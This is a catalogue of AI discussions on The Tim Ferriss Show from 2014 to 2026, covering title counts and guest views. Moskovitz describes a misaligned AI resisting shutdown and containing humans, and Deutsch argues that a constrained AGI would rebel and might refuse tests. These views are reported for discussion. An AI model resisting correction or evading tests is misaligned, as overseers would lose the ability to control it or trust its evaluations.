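# Artificial intelligence on The Tim Ferriss Show: a catalogue of episodes, 2014 to 2026

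## How the episodes were found and how often AI appears in titles

*The Tim Ferriss Show* is an interview podcast by Tim Ferriss, the American investor and author of *The 4-Hour Workweek*. It began in April 2014, with the entrepreneur and investor Kevin Rose as its first guest, and reached episode #891 in late November 2026. In a typical episode, Ferriss spends one to three hours asking someone who excels in investing, sport, business or art for routines and tools that listeners can copy. On the programme's own page, *The Tim Ferriss Show*, Ferriss reports more than a billion downloads and over 800 guests. He describes the show as friendly and free of "gotchas", and he gives guests final cut before the audio goes out. A transcript therefore contains what the guest was willing to publish, which matters when the guest runs or funds a company with a stake in AI.

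AI has never been the show's main subject. It comes up because many guests are technology founders, investors or scientists, and they use some terms that need defining. A large language model is a system trained on text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on one. The counts below are split at its release date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though guests differ on the definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

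### The inclusion rule and the search

The catalogue includes an episode if someone makes a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, what harm they might cause, how they will affect jobs and companies, or who should control them, and the conversation stays on that subject for a while. Naming AI in a list of trends does not qualify, nor does a tip about a transcription app.

The quicker of two ways to find episodes about AI is to search their titles. *All Transcripts from The Tim Ferriss Show!* (the transcript index) lists the show's transcripts by number and title on a single tim.blog page. An episode is AI-titled if its title contains "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence".

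The titles of early episodes are a poor guide to whether they covered AI. Many were little more than a guest's name and a short phrase, such as "The Evolutionary Angel, Naval Ravikant" (#97), and an episode could spend an hour on AI without the title mentioning it. Some recent titles also omit AI. According to Metacast's *The Tim Ferriss Show*, a directory page with episode summaries, the marketing writer Seth Godin discussed the use and misuse of AI in #792, and the philosopher L.A. Paul touched on AI ethics in #796, but neither title mentions the subject. In November 2026 Ferriss answered questions on stage in front of about 3,000 estate agents. His description of that episode (#890) in Apple Podcasts' *The Tim Ferriss Show* mentions "a lot of questions around AI", but the title refers only to "Fast-Changing Times".

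A title search also returns episodes that may not meet the rule. "Current Go-To AI Tools" (#826) sounds like product advice, and "AI + Your Genome" (#812) could be about a health gadget. Deciding such cases requires reading the transcript.

The slower method is to read the transcripts of guests who were likely to talk about AI, such as computer scientists, technology investors, futurists and philosophers who write about the long-term future. Some titles suggest candidates without mentioning AI, as with the technology critic Tristan Harris on "Fighting Skynet" (#387). Keyword searches turn up a few more episodes. In a reply included in Ferriss (2018), his staff advise readers to type "transcripts" and their search term into the blog's search box, then search within each page that comes up. For a term as common as "AI", this produces many passing mentions. The method still misses unlikely guests,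 such as a comedian or strength coach who spends ten minutes on whether machines will take everyone's job, so the catalogue is more complete for people from technology than for anyone else. A few episodes have no transcript. The index marks #385 as having none, and it offers several readings from books as audio only, for copyright reasons.

Air dates have to come from the show notes, the page for each episode on tim.blog with its links, topics and timestamps. Ferriss (2018) put up the index page in September 2018, and transcripts of the early episodes are dated that year regardless of when the episodes were recorded. For example, the interview with the designer Debbie Millman (#214) aired on 12 January 2017, but its transcript was posted on 21 June 2018.

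### The title count

Seven of the episodes from #1 to #637 (about 1.1%) have AI in the title, compared with 17 of those from #638 to #860 (about 7.6%).

| Episode numbers | Numbers in range | Transcripts listed | AI-titled | Share of numbers | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 to #637 | 637 | 610 | 7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| #500 to #637 only | 138 | 120 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| #638 to #860 | 223 | 154 | 17 | 7.6% | 11.0% |
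| #861 to #891 | 31 | not counted | at least 4 | at least 13% | not counted |

The index has no air dates, so the line between #637 and #638 approximates ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The first episode after the release could be a number or two to either side. The title of #645, a holiday edition with "2023 Resolutions", places it at the turn of the year, and no AI-titled episode falls between #612 and #649, so moving the line slightly would not change the split of 7 and 17.

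The index and the podcast feed give different titles for #778. The index lists it as a listener Q&A on how to "Live with Urgency, Find Joy, and Fight Complacency", while the feed, as Metacast reproduces it, has a title that includes "Career Reinvention in The Age of AI". Counting it would bring the later total to 18, or 8.1%, but the table follows the index because the index covers the whole run. The index can therefore understate how often AI appears. It also sometimes shortens titles, and lists Mark Zuckerberg's episode (#582) only as "Founder and CEO of Meta".

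The count for episodes after #860 is a minimum. StationLM's *The Tim Ferriss Show* lists #863, in which the investor Elad Gil discusses "The Misty AI Frontier", under 29 April 2026. Podcast Insider lists #875, a July conversation with "AI Predictions" in its title, and Apple Podcasts adds #886 and #887 from October. Two more episodes probably belong in the count. Podurama's *The Tim Ferriss Show* cuts off the title of #877, a Q&A from July, before any mention of AI, but the episode's description includes the phrase "enduring skills for the age of AI". The title of #870 is unconfirmed. Including both would bring the total to six of 31 episodes, or 19%.

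### Longer titles, reposts and recaps

Some of the rise in AI titles would have happened even if the conversations had stayed the same, because titles began to list more topics. Episode #76, "Rick Rubin, The Seclusive Zen Master", had a title with one idea. When Rubin, a music producer, returned for #649, the title listed half a dozen topics, with "The Future and AI" near the end.

But titles had grown long well before ChatGPT. By about #500 most were already lists of topics, so episodes #500 to #637 make a fairer baseline. Only two of those 138 numbered episodes have AI in the title: #541, with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and #612, with the philosopher Will MacAskill. Measured from this baseline, the share rises from 1.4% to 7.6%, roughly fivefold. With so few early AI titles, just one more would have cut the increase to about three and a half times. Even so, if AI titles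 had been equally common throughout, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Some of the increase may also reflect a change in how episodes were titled rather than in how much they discussed AI. After ChatGPT, the word "AI" drew attention, so anyone writing a long title had a reason to include it. Only reading the transcripts would show how much of the increase this explains.

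Reposts and recaps have the opposite effect, because an episode number does not always mean a new conversation. In replies to readers who could not find certain transcripts, Ferriss's staff explain that #463, #544 and #656 were repeats of older interviews and that #836 consisted of chapters from the audiobook of *The 4-Hour Workweek*. Most such numbers are missing from the index, and they became far more common over time. About 4% of the numbers up to #637 have no entry, compared with 31% from #638 to #860, including all 29 from #737 to #765.

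A stretch for which both lists survive shows what the missing numbers were. Between #776 and #805 the index skips nine numbers, and Metacast has all nine:

- four guided meditations of 12 to 16 minutes
- two monthly recaps
- two selections from the *4-Hour Workweek* audiobook
- a 41-minute piece by the couples therapist Terry Real

None was a new full-length interview. If the other gaps are like these, dividing by episode numbers understates how often AI featured in new conversations after ChatGPT, and the share of listed transcripts is the better measure. That share rose from 1.7% in #500 to #637 to 11.0% in #638 to #860, which is between six and seven times as high.

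The correction is imperfect because the index includes some compilations. The show has also continued to release them, and Podurama lists four in a row, #878 to #881, in August and early September 2026. Compilations can also cause an exchange to be counted twice, because they replay old material under a new number. The recap in #801, for instance, reuses Godin's remarks on AI from #792. This catalogue counts each exchange once, under the episode in which it first appeared.

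Judging by titles alone, AI became a regular topic soon after ChatGPT's release and stayed at about the same level until early 2026. The index lists 81 transcripts from #638 to #736, of which nine (11%) have AI titles. From #766 to #860 it lists 73, of which eight (11%) have AI titles, or nine (12%) if #778 counts. AI titles seem more common in the few months since then, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

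### Guests, hosts and absentees

The kind of episode did change within the later period. A host-led episode is either a listener Q&A by Ferriss alone or a Random Show, his recurring conversation with Kevin Rose.

| Episode numbers | AI-titled episodes with guests | AI-titled host-led episodes |
|---|---|---|
| #1 to #637 | #96 and #164 Kevin Kelly, co-founder of *Wired*; #120 and #612 Will MacAskill; #423 Rana el Kaliouby, computer scientist; #541 Eric Schmidt | #453 |
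| #638 to #860 | #649 Rick Rubin; #662 David Deutsch, physicist, with the investor Naval Ravikant; #669 Kevin Kelly; #686 Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook and Asana; #713 Matt Mullenweg, co-founder of WordPress; #726 Hugh Howey, novelist; #782 Danny Hillis, inventor, with Kevin Kelly; #839 Fei-Fei Li, computer scientist; #840 Bill Gurley, investor | #670, #704, #712, #785, #812, #826, #838, #859 |
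| #861 to #891 | #863 Elad Gil | #875, #886, #887 |

Before ChatGPT, six of the seven AI-titled episodes had a guest. From #638 to #860, nine had guests and eight were host-led. Host-led episodes became more common over this range, with three of the nine up to #736 and five of the eight from #766 to #860. Of the four certain cases since then, three are host-led and one has a guest.

Host-led episodes also give the cleanest test of the long-title problem, because their titles listed topics in both periods. None of the eight episodes labelled Q&A or Random Show from #500 to #637 has AI in the title, but eight of the 17 from #638 to #860 do. Among all other episodes in the index, the share rose less, from two of 112 (1.8%) to nine of 137 (6.6%). So a large part of the increase comes from Ferriss, his oldest friend on the show and his listeners, who send in the questions for the Q&As. However,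 the table doesn't show who brought up AI first, and in a guest interview Ferriss may well be the one who asks about it.

Through episode #860, the index lists no head of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, and nobody whose full-time job is alignment research. The confirmed guests since then include no one from either group. The index records only appearances, so it cannot show whether anyone was invited and declined.

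Several guests had close ties to those companies. Reid Hoffman, a regular since #101, was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on its board. Metacast describes Cyan Banister (#780) as an early investor in DeepMind. Zuckerberg runs a company that builds large AI models, but he appeared on the show before ChatGPT came out. Among the guests in AI-titled episodes, el Kaliouby and Li most clearly made their careers in AI research, and neither is known mainly for work on alignment. Judging by the titles, the dangers of advanced AI came up with MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moskovitz, an entrepreneur who has put a good deal of his fortune into AI safety. Listeners mostly heard second-hand how leading labs test their models and why alignment is technically hard.

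## Episodes from 2014 to November 2022, before ChatGPT

Five of the seven episodes from this period with AI in their titles feature Kevin Kelly, Will MacAskill or Eric Schmidt. The table gives a claim from the transcript for #164 and #541, and a topic from the show notes or title for the other three.

| Episode | Air date | Guest | Main AI claim or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| #96 | 7 August 2015 | Kevin Kelly | Topic: listeners' questions, including whether the singularity will happen |
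| #120 | 22 November 2015 | Will MacAskill | Topic: AI (in the title) and underrated existential threats |
| #164 | 5 June 2016 | Kevin Kelly | Claim: people will buy AI like electricity, and a machine takeover is very unlikely |
| #541 | 25 October 2021 | Eric Schmidt | Claim: AI will transform science within ten years, and AGI may be possible in about 15 |
| #612 | 2 August 2022 | Will MacAskill | Topic: dangers of AI that its own developers consider plausible |

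The other two episodes in Ferriss's index are #423, with Rana el Kaliouby, who co-founded a company that makes software for reading emotions from faces, and #453, a Random Show whose title lists artificial intelligence along with Mike Tyson and the world's best beers. Tristan Harris's episode (#387) is called "Fighting Skynet and Firewalling Attention". Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, so the title suggests a comparison with software that competes for people's attention online. None of these titles contains a claim or shows how much of the conversation was about AI, and the table omits all three episodes.

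It also omits episodes with Sam Harris (#87, #342), Marc Andreessen (#163), Tim Urban (#283), Steve Jurvetson (#317), Yuval Noah Harari (#477) and Martine Rothblatt (#487), whose titles do not mention AI. Ferriss later recommended the Jurvetson episode to listeners who wanted to learn about quantum computing in depth.

### Kevin Kelly: AI as a utility

Kelly answered listeners' questions in his August 2015 episode. Ferriss lists the start time of each question in *Kevin Kelly on Artificial Intelligence and Designer Babies*. One listener asked whether and when the technological singularity, the point at which machines improve faster than people can follow, would happen. The listed times leave 25 seconds for that question and Kelly's answer. Another listener asked which threat no one was expecting. Kelly seems to have named a shrinking population, since people argued with him about it in the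 comments. One commenter admired the connection he drew between electricity, the internet and AI.

Kelly explained the electricity comparison at length in June 2016, the day before the release of *The Inevitable*, his book on where digital technology would go over the next 20 to 30 years. Ferriss (2018) transcribes the explanation in full in *Kevin Kelly*. The argument starts with the Industrial Revolution, when artificial power replaced the muscles of people and animals. Farmers, for example, electrified the hand pump. Kelly expected people to add intelligence to everything they had electrified, which he called "cognifying" it. The driver of a 240-horsepower car has the power of 240 horses, and he expected that in time she would also have something like 250 minds, bought from the cloud. He said Google was already selling image recognition at 60 cents per thousand uses.

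Kelly thought of AIs as narrow tools, and preferred the phrase "artificial smartness". He argued that nobody is alarmed when a calculator beats people at arithmetic. People want computers to drive, he said, because they don't get distracted, as a person might, by an argument or by wondering whether the stove is on. He also expected each success to go unnoticed, because people stop calling something AI once it works. His example was an earpiece that would translate Chinese into English as the other person spoke, which he expected in about five years. He thought conversation would be the main way of using AI "for a very long time".

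Kelly predicted that at least half of American truck drivers would lose those jobs within 20 years, by 2036, but he still expected automation to create more jobs than it destroyed. He said machines would take over any task that people measure by productivity or efficiency, in offices as well as factories. People would keep inefficient work, such as nursing and science. Science is inefficient because scientists have to make mistakes to learn. As evidence, he pointed out that most things were getting cheaper while concerts, travel, coaching, nursing care and weddings cost more each year. These prices suggest that human attention is hard to automate, but they don't show that there will be enough of this work for everyone who needs it, or that a former long-haul driver could get it.

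Ferriss asked what Kelly would say to people who feared Skynet, or the summoning of demons that no one could control. Kelly called it possible but very unlikely. When Ferriss asked why, Kelly said he had many reasons but gave only one, that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, which has no bearing on whether people could control it. Ferriss did not press him and moved on to virtual reality. Later, when Ferriss asked what people should stop worrying about, Kelly put AI "taking over and killing us all" at the top of the list, just ahead of genetically modified crops. His view of AI as a set of narrow tools better supports that confidence, since a narrow tool such as a calculator doesn't make plans. But this argument works only if AI stays narrow, and people who fear a takeover expect that it won't.

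War did frighten Kelly. He had just seen a documentary about Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel built to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges. He said governments could not even discuss rules for such weapons because they kept them secret. He also worried about drones that choose their own targets. In 2016, pilots in Nevada steered American drones, and a chain of command approved each strike. Kelly expected pressure for drones that could decide alone, because involving a human in every decision takes time.

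Ferriss raised an argument then common in Silicon Valley, that groups such as DeepMind had ethics committees and the real danger was a fast-moving developer in China or elsewhere with no such caution. Kelly would not guess who might cause a disaster. He answered that no one had a monopoly, because AI needed neural networks, cheap video-game chips and a great deal of data, and Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba had the data. Earlier he had said that network effects would leave one or two dominant players in AI. Both claims could be true if many developers compete at first and one or two later dominate, though he did not say so. He expected some kind of AI disaster, followed by calls to halt research and cut off federal funding, and he wanted people to prepare so that they would not panic. He thought AI was coming regardless, but that who owned it and how they structured it were still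 undecided.

### Will MacAskill: from charity to the long-term future

MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. His first interview, in November 2015, followed his book *Doing Good Better*. The Tim Ferriss Show (2022) summarizes that conversation as covering underrated existential threats, a scientific approach to charity, the perils of following your passion, and frameworks for life decisions. The summary also mentions the question, central to his later work, of whether to spend money on the poorest people alive or on future generations.

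By August 2022 that question had become the main subject. MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, his case for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The show's topic list has almost six minutes on value lock-in, in which one set of values, good or bad, becomes so entrenched that it persists for ages. The book treats AGI as one way this could happen. Another eight minutes cover the most concerning threats of the next ten years.

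AI then gets its own segment of nearly 12 minutes, the longest in the second half of the interview, labelled "Perils of AI considered plausible by the people who create it". In 2015, existential risk had been one of several topics in a conversation largely about giving and careers. Seven years later, and four months before ChatGPT, Ferriss and MacAskill spent a good part of an interview on what might go wrong in the coming decade.

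### Eric Schmidt: science, war and AGI

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. He had been on the show before (#367) to talk about the business coach Bill Campbell. He returned with a new book, *The Age of AI*, written with Henry Kissinger, then 98, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He also had a stake in the subject because he was "heavily involved" with DeepMind, which Google owns. Ferriss opens *Eric Schmidt* by admitting to "tremendous insecurity" about how little he understands AI, and he often asks for definitions. Schmidt defines AI as a system that gets better through learning.

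Schmidt built his case for science on three recent events. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players with moves no one had found in 2,500 years. Researchers at MIT used AI to screen about a hundred million compounds and found halicin, a possible new antibiotic. The third was GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Schmidt stressed that the people who train such a model don't know what it has learned and have to question it to find out. He expected strategy, discovery and language to come together within ten years "and transform everything".

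Schmidt described a method of discovery in which a computer generates a huge number of candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best, whereas a chemist might try seven compounds in a day. AI can also approximate a process that scientists understand but that takes too much computation to calculate directly. Schmidt had funded a Caltech group that modelled clouds this way to improve climate forecasts. A physicist friend of his wanted an assistant that would read every new paper overnight and tell him which ones disagreed. Schmidt expected the largest gains in biology, where even a single cell was too complicated to model.

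He was less consistent about how far to trust these systems. Early on he said that a computer should drive the car, and that a properly trained computer does not make the observational mistakes doctors make. Later he said that AI is imprecise and makes mistakes, and that nobody should use it for life-critical decisions such as flying a plane. Although his earlier claims were about recognising images rather than AI in general, they included driving, which is also life-critical.

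Schmidt's main concern about war was speed. In one of his scenarios, North Korea launches a cyberattack on the United States, China blocks it, and America counterattacks, all within about ten milliseconds. In another, an AI tells a ship's commander that a missile no human can see will arrive in 15 seconds, and recommends pressing a button. Schmidt had helped write the US military's AI principles, which require human authorisation. He supported them, but thought the commander would press the button with three seconds left. The commander would then have authorised a decision he could not check, which makes human authorisation a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Schmidt's scenario keeps a person in the decision, though with little influence over it, whereas Kelly had foreseen drones that cut people out to save time.

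Schmidt thought the United States was slightly ahead of China, which was spending billions and aimed to dominate AI by 2030. He thought Cold War containment would not work, because software and ideas leak. He wanted the United States to invest enough to stay ahead while opening talks on the limits of automatic war. Those aims are in tension. By his own account, the United States would have a reason to strike first if China were about to build an AGI that could defeat any American defence, and China could reason the same way about an American lead. He also did not expect any country to limit itself voluntarily. Ferriss said it sounded terrifying, and asked what Schmidt would personally like AI to do for him.

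Schmidt defined AGI more strictly than most, as a computer with human-like strategy and capability that also had a sense of its own purpose and could decide what to do next. Optimists expected one within ten years and pessimists much later or never, and he settled on "let's say 15 years", or about 2036. When Ferriss asked what was missing, Schmidt said that the field needed one or two more breakthroughs, and that some researchers thought it would take a hundred times more computing power. He said computing power doubled every two to three years. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so his figures give a date between 2035 and 2041, with the 15-year estimate near the early end. This calculation leaves out spending, and a company willing to buy ten times as many chips would reach the hundredfold increase years sooner.

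He thought the first AGIs would be so expensive that only a few would exist, and that governments would have to guard them like nuclear weapons. He imagined an evil person asking one how to kill a million people and getting a usable answer. He called an uprising by the machines themselves "a movie fiction", very far off and hopefully never a problem. He defined AGI as a machine that sets its own objectives, but never discussed the possibility that it might set ones its owners dislike. Ferriss asked good questions about dates and quantum computers but did not raise this possibility either.

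Ferriss asked how programmers could give AI morals. Schmidt began with bias, since a system that learns from society's data absorbs its prejudices. He expected developers to pair a system that knows everything with a second one that limits it and refuses forbidden questions. He thought each society, not engineers, should decide what to forbid, choosing from the range of options the technology offers. He compared this to street cameras, which are widely accepted in Britain but opposed in Germany, where people remember the Stasi.

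He proposed few specific rules, and mostly set out cases that lawmakers would have to settle:

- A self-driving car rolls through a stop sign and cannot explain why. The ticket could go to the passenger, the car or its manufacturer, or the fault could lie in the training data.
- A child grows up with a talking teddy bear that gets smarter every year, and no one knows what values it teaches or how the child will get on with other children.
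- Everyone has an AI assistant that filters out misinformation and makes other machines prove they are human. Racists have one too, and someone must decide whether it may share their views.

Schmidt was firmest about social media. He strongly favoured free speech for people but not "amplification by computers", which could make one person's false idea look like a popular movement. He expected AI to learn which falsehood to tell first so that people would believe whatever came next, and thought online life would become "impossibly confusing" within a decade. Fifteen years earlier, he had told people who disliked the internet to turn it off. He now said the internet was no longer optional, so governments would regulate it, each in its own way.

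Schmidt was reassuring about jobs. He said AI would take over repetitive work, such as the watching that takes up much of military life, but would not soon replace what he and Ferriss did. Earlier, though, when Ferriss joked about generating interviews so that he no longer had to chase guests, Schmidt replied that people were already building such a thing, and that the show's archive had enough audio and video to imitate Ferriss.

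### Schmidt's forecasts in late 2026

Five years later, Schmidt seems to have been right about AI's value to science but too cautious about its pace. He said that the protein-folding work of DeepMind and a University of Washington group would merit Nobel prizes if humans had done it. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the chemistry prize for predicting protein structures, and David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for designing new proteins. Schmidt also expected AI to answer previously unanswered questions in mathematics and physics within a decade. In mathematics, this took less than five years. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

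His worst forecast may be one he made in passing at the end, when he told Ferriss that a computer as smart as the physicist Richard Feynman was "a very long time from now". *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. That result makes "a very long time" hard to defend, though it doesn't settle the comparison, because the problems were well defined and much of Feynman's gift lay in choosing which problems to work on.

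Schmidt's AGI forecast has ten years left to run, but some insiders now expect AGI much sooner. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65% (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Schmidt's definition of AGI also required a sense of purpose, so Legg's forecast could come true without contradicting Schmidt's.

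Schmidt also reported an industry consensus that quantum computers able to break everyday encryption were eight to ten years away, or 2029 to 2031. In December 2026, before that period, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

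## Episodes from December 2022 to the end of 2024

Ferriss lists eleven episodes from this period with AI in their titles. The table gives a claim from the transcript for #662, #669, #686 and #782, and a topic from the title for the other seven.

| Episode | Air date | Guest | Main AI claim or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| #649 | Early 2023 | Rick Rubin | Topic: the future and AI |
| #662 | 23 March 2023 | David Deutsch, with Naval Ravikant | Claim: AGI is possible but not close, and an AGI would be a person |
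| #669 | 26 April 2023 | Kevin Kelly | Claim: AIs work like interns, and take over tasks rather than jobs |
| #670 | Spring 2023 | None (Random Show) | Topic: AI companions |
| #686 | Summer 2023 | Dustin Moskovitz | Claim: AI could help people make bioweapons or could escape control, and there may be too little time to prevent it |
| #704 | Late 2023 | None (Q&A) | Topic: AI companions |
| #712 | About New Year 2024 | None (Random Show) | Topic: AI upheaval |
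| #713 | Early 2024 | Matt Mullenweg | Topic: thriving in an AI world |
| #726 | 13 March 2024 | Hugh Howey | Topic: how AI will upend people's lives |
| #782 | 12 December 2024 | Danny Hillis, with Kevin Kelly | Claim: today's AI is human intelligence running on a machine |
| #785 | About the end of 2024 | None (Random Show) | Topic: predictions for 2025 |

The exact dates come from show notes, such as The Tim Ferriss Show (2023) for Deutsch's episode. The other dates are estimates based on episode numbers, titles and events the guests mention. The table omits #637, with the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, and #677, *Heresies*, which Kelly co-hosted with the legal scholar Noah Feldman. Wolfram's episode came out close to ChatGPT's release. Neither title mentions AI, though Wolfram's includes "Computational Thinking as a Superpower".

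### David Deutsch: AGIs as people

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, appeared with Naval Ravikant, who asked most of the questions. In Ferriss's transcript, *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, Deutsch said that AGI was "definitely possible" and that he didn't think anyone was near it, though he would love to be wrong. The episode's title refers to "The Inevitability of Artificial General Intelligence", but it was Ravikant who said "inevitable", and he was describing other people's opinion.

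The argument that a machine could think as people do starts with Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Deutsch later extended the idea to physics, arguing that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to think as people do. Nobody yet knows what sets such a program apart from others, and the argument doesn't show when anyone will find one. It also won't persuade people who believe that a simulated mind, like a simulated storm, would lack something the original has.

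Deutsch calls anything that can create new explanations a person. Humans are people by this definition, and AGIs and intelligent aliens would be too. He included the explanations people make up all day in ordinary life, and wasn't thinking mainly of physics papers.

Deutsch described AI as "in many ways the opposite of AGI". A good chess program wins, and a good chatbot answers the question in decent English without saying anything offensive. There are a trillion wrong outputs for every right one, he said, so engineers improve an AI by ruling out more of its possible outputs. By contrast, someone who studied a perfect AGI's program could prove that it was able to produce any output, or none at all. An AGI might refuse to take a test because it suspected what the testers would do to it afterwards. Deutsch concluded that no test of behaviour could identify an AGI, although he also agreed with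 Turing that people would know one when they saw it.

Taken literally, the requirement that no output be impossible is too easy to meet. Even a program that types random letters meets it. A language model does too, in principle, because it picks each fragment of text at random from a list of probabilities, none of which is exactly zero unless its developers cut the list short. Deutsch admitted that he was speaking loosely. His more useful point was that a mind constantly rejects ideas but can also question the standards it uses to reject them. A chess program never chooses to play checkers instead, or to value a good game over winning.

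Deutsch thought that building such a mind would take a new philosophical theory but not much computing power. Turing had expected thinking machines by 2000, on computers with a few megabytes of memory. Deutsch thought Turing was wrong about the date but was inclined to agree about the amount of memory.

All this made him hostile to alignment research. He said the field assumes that an AGI would have one basic motivation, which engineers must get right to keep it from turning everything into paperclips. He thought a mind built that way would not be general, and so could not be an AGI. He said that engineers who limited what an AGI could think would be crippling a person, and that the AGI would rebel as caged humans do. In his view, parents keep a child from becoming a new Hitler by explaining why Hitler's ideas were bad, and he saw no reason to treat an AGI differently. He also expected children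 and AGIs to correct their makers.

Deutsch accepted that there is no upper limit on the mistakes an AGI could make, and said people would need error-correcting ways of dealing with AGIs. He offered free speech as a model but nothing designed for a mind unlike ours, because he thought all people, AGIs included, can understand and do the same things. Even so, an AGI might think a thousand times faster than a human or run as a million copies. Societies have never relied on explanation alone to stop dictators. They also have courts, police and rival politicians, which work because no one person is much stronger than everyone else.

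### Deutsch's criterion and the proofs of 2026

To meet Deutsch's criterion, an AI would have to create a new explanation while being free to reject the question and revise its standards for a good answer. Three results from 2026 make a reasonable test. The first is an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances. The second is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, found with Anthropic's Fable model. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The third is a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-written proof.

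All three results were new, but they differ in how much they explain. A counterexample shows that a claim is false but may not give a deeper reason. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come closer to what Deutsch meant, because they explain why no short calculation of a certain kind can exist. They also weaken his contrast between eliminating wrong answers and being creative, since the answer left after a system discards a trillion wrong ones may still be an idea nobody had thought of.

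The results don't meet the rest of Deutsch's criterion, so by his standard they don't show that AGI has arrived. Human mathematicians posed all three problems decades ago, and a correct proof is a fixed goal, much as winning is in chess. The results give no evidence that the models could have lost interest in the problem or decided that a different one mattered more.

No theorem could show it, however, because Deutsch ruled out tests of behaviour in advance. This is awkward for a follower of Karl Popper, the philosopher who made testability the mark of science, and Deutsch said in the interview that a theory people understand must be testable. He could reply that the test should examine the program and not its output, but he said he knew of no precise description of what to look for. His distinction between AI and AGI has therefore not been refuted as of 2026, but it is little help in predicting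 how capable or dangerous an AI that falls short of AGI might become.

### Dustin Moskovitz: the dangers of AI and its uses at work

Moskovitz was running Asana, whose software helps companies keep track of their work, and had just written in *Fortune* that AI would make work "more human" (Moskovitz, 2023, *Asana CEO*). He was also one of the largest funders of effective altruism, including work on the risks of advanced AI. In the interview, which Ferriss transcribed, he said he knew OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "very well" and was "closely involved" with the team at Anthropic. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. Moskovitz later stepped down as chief executive and is now Asana's chairman, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*.

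In the show's chapter list, AI takes up almost 30 minutes, 16 of them on risks and the rest on benefits. Ferriss asked how likely each risk was. Moskovitz gave no numbers, but said he put the chance of disaster lower than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Moskovitz started with the danger he thought experts agreed on most.

That danger was bioweapons. Some people already want to engineer a deadly pathogen, and a language model could help them whenever they got stuck. In 2023 the models helped only a little, but Moskovitz worried about what they could do in one to three more generations. He said biology has no ingredient that governments can restrict the way they restrict uranium, and compared the problem to 3D-printed guns. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for dangerous customers and cut them off, but if it releases a model for anyone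 to download, users can easily remove the safeguards.

The other big danger was misalignment. People can't agree on what fairness means, so they can hardly specify it for a machine that tries to achieve its goal as fully as possible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more control and no risk of being switched off, an argument known as instrumental convergence. Humans are most likely to switch a machine off, so a powerful enough system might try to contain them. Moskovitz said this didn't require consciousness. He pointed out that developers could not yet reliably stop chatbots from threatening users or giving out a recipe for napalm.

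He worried more about competition than about any single laboratory. He said that when people describe how to make AI safe, they picture one careful company testing its system in a sealed box. He believed that company would behave well, but thought there were at least ten others, each of which would lose time and money by being equally careful.

Moskovitz's proposed solutions were weaker than his account of the problem. He compared AI safety to seatbelts, traffic rules and driving licences, which are mostly matters of law. But when Ferriss asked how to reward companies for being careful, or force them to be, Moskovitz talked about persuasion. He wanted laboratories to talk to one another and more of their leaders to care about safety as much as he believed Altman and Anthropic's founders did. He conceded that the race might overwhelm good intentions. His praise of those leaders deserves some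 caution because they were his friends and associates.

He was more concrete about defending against disease. Health authorities could test blood samples from a random group of people in every major city, or look for new pathogens in sewage, to catch an outbreak before it spread worldwide. He also hoped that a form of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air would become as common as air conditioning, once researchers had checked its long-term effects on health. These defences would help against any pandemic, whether or not AI had a part in it.

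Moskovitz had read Deutsch closely. He recommended *The Beginning of Infinity* and accepted its main lesson, that people can generally solve any problem the laws of physics allow. For example, television makers once feared running out of a material they needed for cathode-ray tubes, but then liquid-crystal screens made it unnecessary. He differed from Deutsch on time because he thought that hard problems usually take decades to solve, while extremely powerful AI might arrive within ten years, or even the following year.

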